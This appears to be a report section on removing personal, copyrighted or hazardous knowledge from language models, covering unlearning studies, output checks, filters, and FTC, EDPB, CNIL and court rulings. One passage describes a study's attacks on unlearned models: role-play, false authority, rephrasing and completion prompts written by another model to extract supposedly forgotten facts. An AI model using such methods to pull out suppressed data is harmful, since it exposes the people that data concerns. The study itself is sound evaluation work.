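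A deployer should not put the full text of a deletion list in every request, because a prompt that lists secrets can also give them away. Users may persuade the model to repeat the prompt, and other companies may see it in transit. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a test in which HD Moore, of the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests containing fake, traceable secrets to AI services between July and November 2026. Strangers tried to use some of the secrets, in several cases within hours, and at least three providers showed signs of compromise. Some links were opened days later, even though the requests used a setting that promised zero retention.

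### The Microsoft study

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared ICUL and SPUL with four methods that change the weights. The team came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research presented the work in November 2026 in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors in TOFU, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (40, 200 or 400 questions). Besides NPO, SimNPO and RMU, they used AltPO, which lowers the probability of the original answer and raises that of plausible alternatives. Forget Quality tests how closely the treated model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model trained without them. A score near 1 means the test detected no difference between the two models.

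The researchers then attacked the four weight-changing methods, using only the smallest forget set. Another language model wrote prompts and revised the ones that failed. The prompts used role-play, claims of special authority, rephrased questions, or passages for the model to complete. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a successful attack.

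| Method | Changes weights | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Attack success, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Yes | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Yes | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Yes | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | No | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | No | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
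| Untreated model | | | | | 87.5% |

The prompt-based methods' scores fall almost to zero as the forget set grows, probably because the larger test is more sensitive, which casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' description of the drop as a collapse. In TOFU's standard definition, Forget Quality is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance if the two models behaved alike. With ten times as many questions, the same difference gives a much smaller p-value. The scores imply that the largest gap between the two models' score distributions shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14 for SPUL and from 0.20 to 0.12 for ICUL, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger test detected a difference that the smaller one was too weak to establish. The comparison between methods still holds, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored above 0.9 on the same 400 questions. SPUL also left the model much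 less useful, with a score for retained ability of 0.23, compared with around 0.5 for the weight-changing methods.

The attack figures call for similar caution. The researchers did not attack a model that had never been trained on the authors, so the success rate after complete forgetting is unknown. It would not be zero, because such a model would still make up answers. Some would be correct by chance, on questions such as the author's gender, and the judge would count some of the false ones as leaks. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the judge was wrong about three, and two of those were made-up answers it had counted as leaks.

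Even so, the hand check found clear leaks, including complete answers reproduced word for word. Prompts that merely asked for a full factual answer succeeded 77.5 to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded least often, at 45 to 70%, although Ye and colleagues had found that this format leaked the most. A deployer who tests only one format may therefore miss a leak.

Plain questions in seven other languages gave a leak rate of only 2.95%, but this may understate the leakage because it was measured by word overlap with a reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese could share no words with them, which could explain why the rate for both languages was zero.

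The study has no attack results for ICUL or SPUL. Both leave every weight unchanged, so there is little reason to expect them to resist attacks better than the four methods that Gupta and colleagues attacked.

### Checking answers against a list

A deployer can also let the model answer freely and check the answer before the user sees it. Kim and colleagues built a system called CURE that does this. The model writes a draft, and a search program compares the question and the draft with a list of facts the system must not reveal, picking out the closest matches by shared words. A corrector then checks whether the draft leaks any of the matched facts. If it does, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise, the user gets it unchanged.

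Checking the draft helps with indirect questions. One of TOFU's invented authors is a Taiwanese writer whose father is a civil engineer. A filter on incoming questions may detect her name but miss a question about "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". The draft answer still contains the father's profession, so a search can find the match. On indirect questions, CURE cut leakage by 69.2% from the untreated model's level, which left nearly a third of it. RMU cut leakage by 6.7%, and ECO, which detects sensitive questions and corrupts them before they reach the model, cut it by 11.2%.

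The table shows Kim and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B. They counted an answer as valid if it was one of the options offered.

| Method | Biology hazard questions | Valid answers on these | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.5% | 97.3% | 54.6% |
| Instructions | 52.6% | 94.5% | 44.3% |
| RMU | 1.9% | 7.5% | 50.4% |
| ECO | 0.9% | 1.6% | 52.9% |
| CURE | 0.1% | 97.4% | 54.5% |

CURE's 0.1% is far below the roughly 25% that a model without the knowledge would get by guessing. If the system is still choosing one of the options, it has to recognise the right answer and avoid it to score that low. A user who repeats a question could learn something from which option it never picks. This matters less for an open question about a private person, since there is no short list of options to eliminate.

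With the check, answers took 1.32 times as long on average. The increase was small because the system rewrites a draft only when it detects a leak. Adding an exclusion requires a new line in the list but no new training. CURE stayed stable over 20 successive requests, whereas NPO ruined the model after a few and RMU left the model with about 75% of its original usefulness.

CURE's corrector is a LoRA adapter on the model itself, so the full system needs the weights. A version without the trained corrector is closer to what a customer of a hosted model could build, since the customer could send the draft back with the matching exclusions and ask for a revision. This version lowered the average score on the hazard questions from 49.5% to 32.0%, while instructions alone lowered it to 43.1%. It hardly changed the MMLU score, but only 72% of its answers to the hazard questions were valid. A deployer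 could also run a small open-weight model as the checker on its own server, which keeps the exclusion list away from the provider.

The list is a problem because it contains, in readable form, exactly what someone asked the deployer to forget. The drafts contain it too, so the deployer has to keep them out of its logs.

### Filters, document stores and the provider

An output filter is a simpler check. For fixed strings such as telephone numbers, a program can search each answer and block a match. The deployer can store a keyed hash of each number instead of the number itself. A keyed hash is a scrambled code that only someone with the secret key can reproduce, and the program compares it with the code for any number in the answer. This works well unless a user asks for the digits as words or with a letter between them. To block whole subjects, the deployer needs a classifier, which catches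 more rewordings but also blocks harmless answers. Ready-made tools such as Llama Guard and Nvidia NeMo can filter both requests and answers. Oualha notes that systems with such guardrails may still face jailbreaks and attempts to extract the prompt.

Deleting from a document store, by contrast, can remove knowledge completely. Many products search a company's own files and put relevant passages into the prompt. If the model got a fact only from those passages, deleting them removes the fact, and no prompt can recover it. The deployer has to delete the search index entries, cached answers and summaries as well as the original file.

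Removing knowledge is harder in products that remember past conversations. Zhang Cheng (2026), in *删了聊天记录，AI就真能忘掉你的秘密吗？*, warns that deleting chat records from an agent's long-term memory may remove the information only superficially. For example, if a user deletes a message about an illness, the memory may still hold a note about weekly hospital visits, from which a model can guess that the user is ill. The deployer should look for everything the system derived from the deleted message, then test the product with indirect questions about what was deleted.

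Only the provider can remove knowledge from a hosted model's weights. A useful request includes the prompts that drew out the information, the answers, the dates and the model version, so that the provider can reproduce the problem. Tan and Gong would let people specify only what to remove, not what to keep. The provider would then choose what to protect, so a deployer whose product depends on related knowledge should send examples of answers it still needs.

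The provider might respond by adding a filter, by unlearning or by promising to change the data for its next model, and the deployer can't easily tell which. The deployer can rerun the old prompts, reworded and in several formats, to check whether the model still reveals the information. A small customer has little power to insist on more. It can move to another provider, but if the information was on the public web, that provider's model may well have learned it too.

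## When the law requires removal

A small customer can't force a provider to remove anything, but a regulator or a court sometimes can. Consumer protection, privacy and copyright law have all led to removal requirements, mostly for records such as photographs or song lyrics rather than for capabilities such as knowledge of virology. The effect of a requirement depends on whether the party it binds has the means to comply, and on whether a simpler measure such as an output filter is enough.

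### Orders to delete a model

The strictest orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. One was against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for most users without letting them switch it off, and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that the FTC approved the final settlement on 6 May 2021. Everalbum had to delete the photographs, the face data derived from them without consent, and the models built with this data.

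The order defines those models as any "developed in whole or in part using" the users' biometric information (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). This wording seems to rule out unlearning, because a model that has unlearned the photographs was still developed using them. It is less clear whether the definition covers a student distilled from that model, but the teacher learned from the photographs, so a company that relied on distillation would be taking a risk. Only retraining without the photographs clearly complies. The definition applies however small the share of affected data, because "in part" has no lower limit.

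The strictness makes sense if the purpose is to take away what a company gained by acting improperly. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* argues that a company allowed to keep the model would keep that gain, and quotes FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra's statement that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". On that view, it doesn't matter whether anyone could recover a photograph from the weights.

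This settlement followed the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had already covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, although the Washington Legal Foundation thought the settlement was the first of its kind. Later orders required companies to delete models or algorithms in cases about WW International's diet app for children (2022), Ring's home cameras (2023) and Rite Aid's use of face recognition in shops (2023). None of these later orders involved a general-purpose language model.

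At the prices estimated earlier, the compute to replace a deleted model would cost $31,000 to $63,000 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and $0.7 to $1.4 billion for a frontier model. The small firm could still suffer more, because it may have only one product and no income until the replacement is ready. A frontier lab could move its customers to another model, unless its models were all trained on the same data, which is likely when a lab reuses its corpus. A lab ordered to delete every model at once would probably spend years contesting the order in court, whereas Everalbum settled.

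### When a model contains personal data

In the EU, the right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide this case by case. A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set, whether directly from the weights or through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

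A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can't pass this test, because it is designed to reproduce that person's data. Other models may pass in one setting and fail in another. The EDPB expects authorities to ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which unknown people may attack with unknown methods. Passing tests against known attacks doesn't show that a model can resist other attacks.

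Output filters have limited value here. The EDPB accepts that they can make personal data harder to get through queries, but notes that they may do nothing to stop extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Unlearning has the same problem. If fine-tuning that costs a few dollars restores a person's details, a developer who has published the weights will struggle to argue that the model is anonymous. A host could argue this more convincingly, because its users can only send prompts.

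The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, add that whether information is anonymous may vary from one organisation to another. The same weights could then be personal data for a lab that can extract names from them and anonymous for a customer that can't.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects that large language models trained on public sources will usually contain personal data. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) therefore covers what a developer must do when someone asks for their data to be erased.

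### What the authorities ask for

The CNIL calls retraining the most effective response. A developer may handle requests together in periodic retraining. The GDPR allows one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Mistral's two-month run and three weeks of post-training would fit into three months only if the company started almost at once, and the five-month frontier run would not fit. The CNIL lets developers use filters until the next training run, or permanently if retraining would be disproportionate, provided they can show that users can't get around the filters.

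It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in outputs over a list of the people who have objected. Such a list would itself need protection, and its effect on the outputs could help an attacker work out who is on it.

A developer can also refuse some requests. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that describes people's public roles properly, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a customer finds that an insurer's model reveals the settlement of his claim, and the developer must offer a solution. The outcomes differ partly because the insurance data is more sensitive, which is reasonable. But considering cost also weakens the right to erasure as models get larger, even though the companies that train the largest models have the most money. Periodic retraining reduces this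 problem, because a lab about to train its next model can drop a person's records at little extra cost.

The EDPB lists stronger measures for cases where a developer collected the data unlawfully. An authority can fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. In judging whether a measure is proportionate, the authority has to consider whether retraining could correct the violation and whether it is technically and financially feasible. No European authority seems to have ordered a developer to delete a large language model under this power. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that a court set the decision aside after the company challenged it.

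The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft for consultation, concede that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data, such as health records scraped by accident, the draft says developers should first filter before collecting, then delete what they find in the dataset, and update their output filters at once if the model reveals any. It lists unlearning as something to consider in the longer term. If unlearning could one day guarantee deletion, the EDPB would accept it as an alternative to filters or retraining. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission that deletion is difficult but objects that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its requirements accordingly. The objection is fair for a developer that has already trained its model, since most of the effective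 steps come before training.

### What a deployer must check

A company that deploys someone else's model can't correct the original training, but the EDPB expects it to assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The company should ask where the data came from, whether any came from a data breach, and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a declaration of conformity that includes a statement of compliance with data protection law. The declaration is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained lawfully.

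A deployer can easily look up past rulings, but finding out where the data came from is much harder because most developers disclose little. A small deployer may therefore have to rely on the developer's written assurances. The EDPB also gives some credit for filters and access limits that the deployer can't circumvent. This favours hosted models, because anyone who runs downloaded weights can remove such limits.

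If the developer retrains, the CNIL expects it to supply the new version to its users, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use only up-to-date versions. The developer should also encourage people with old copies to delete or replace them. A contract could work well with business customers, but it would be of little use against strangers who downloaded the weights years ago.

### Memorised works in Munich and London

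Two courts ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether weights can contain copies of copyrighted works. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and on 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained them. The court described the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models" and considered it irrelevant how memorisation works in detail (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the dataset but not memorising the lyrics in the model.

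Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still pending at the Higher Regional Court in September 2026.

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that removing training data from a model is difficult but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The law firm suggests filters, licences and retraining for future versions. A filter would keep users from seeing the lyrics but, by the court's reasoning, would leave a copy in the weights. Moving the weights to servers outside Germany would end the storage in Germany without removing the lyrics from the model.

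Unlearning might work better here than under an FTC order. Only nine sets of lyrics would have to be removed, and the court relied on the fact that simple prompts produced them. If the model no longer produced the lyrics, OpenAI could argue that they were no longer reproducibly fixed, even if fine-tuning could restore them. GEMA would presumably reply that the model still contains them in a recoverable form.

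In the London case, Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. On 4 November, the High Court accepted that a model could be an "article" under the relevant law but rejected the rest of the argument. In the passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that the model's weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one, and are only the product of learned patterns.

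The conflict between the Munich and London rulings may be narrower than in The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, which presents them as direct opposites. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of the works. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the Munich court was wrong to treat incidental memorisation in training as copying.

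In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the ground that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) quotes a High Court judge as saying that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

Even if Getty wins, the effect may depend on how people get the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability imported weights into the UK only for the downloadable version and kept those for the web version on servers abroad. A company that hosts its model abroad could therefore escape liability that a developer of open-weight models could not. The Munich ruling could also create liability for a German company that runs downloaded weights on its own server. If the weights contain the lyrics, the court's reasoning suggests that the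 company is storing a copy, though the ruling bound only OpenAI.

### What settlements have reached

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its Claude models. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that the training was fair use but that downloading and keeping pirated books for a central library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, but not to delete, retrain or change any model.

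This follows from the judge's ruling that the library was unlawful and the training lawful. The payment was larger than the estimated compute cost of training a frontier model, so cost alone doesn't explain it. But retraining would not have compensated the authors for past copying.

A settlement can cover existing models if the parties agree. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno agreed to retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones. This amounts to retraining, timed to coincide with a new release. Other rights holders may get less than they expect. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy warns musicians that a promise to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model no longer retains them.

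### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that trained it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for any other. At the speeds and prices used earlier, the lower threshold comes to about 23,000 H100-hours, or $46,000 to $93,000.

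The table applies the one-third rule to the removal methods whose compute the report's earlier estimates cover.

| Treatment | Share of original training compute | Makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning from 3,200 passages | Under 0.001% | No |
| Unlearning, one pass over 8% of the corpus | 16 to 21% | No |
| Unlearning, two passes over 8% of the corpus | 32 to 43% | Only if the method also runs a frozen copy |
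| UNDO, about half the robustness | About 40% | Yes |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 80 to 107% | Yes |

A student model trained from random weights is probably a new model rather than a modification. If so, and if it is large and general enough, whoever trains it is its provider.

The new provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modified model, these duties cover only the modification, so the paperwork should be manageable for anyone who can afford the compute. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk. The rule uses compute to measure how much someone has changed a model. This is sensible in general, but it has the awkward result that a company that removes knowledge thoroughly takes on duties that a company that merely suppresses it avoids. The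 rule doesn't require either company to remove anything, and data protection and copyright law still apply to a fine-tuner who stays below the limit.

### Whether an output filter should be enough

These duties often fall on a party that can't remove the knowledge, or excuse one that can. A frontier lab can retrain, but the CNIL's approach lets it argue that retraining would cost too much, and a host may be able to avoid a copyright ruling by keeping its weights abroad. A company that runs downloaded weights may hold the same personal data or lyrics but only be able to suppress them. A developer that has published its weights can obey an order to delete its own copy, but everyone else's copies stay in use.

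Accepting output filters as compliance would ease this mismatch, because a deployer can add one without access to the weights or the training corpus. Filters also take effect immediately, and a person whose medical history appears in a chatbot's answers may care little about what remains in weights that nobody outside the company can read. Requiring retraining for each request would use enormous amounts of compute for small gains in privacy, and might lead authorities to refuse more requests.

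A filter leaves the data within reach of anyone who steals the weights or finds a wording that the filter misses. A developer that can satisfy the law with a filter also has less reason to clean its corpus before the next training run. Rights holders and the FTC complain that a company built a product on data it had no right to use, and filtering the output doesn't address that complaint.

A filter should count as removal when the harm lies in disclosure, the weights stay with a host, and the host has to drop the records from its next training run. Without that last condition, a temporary measure would become permanent. A filter shouldn't count for published weights or where the law aims to take away what a company gained from the data. In those cases, a regulator that accepts a filter because retraining is too expensive has decided to leave the data in place, and should tell the people affected.
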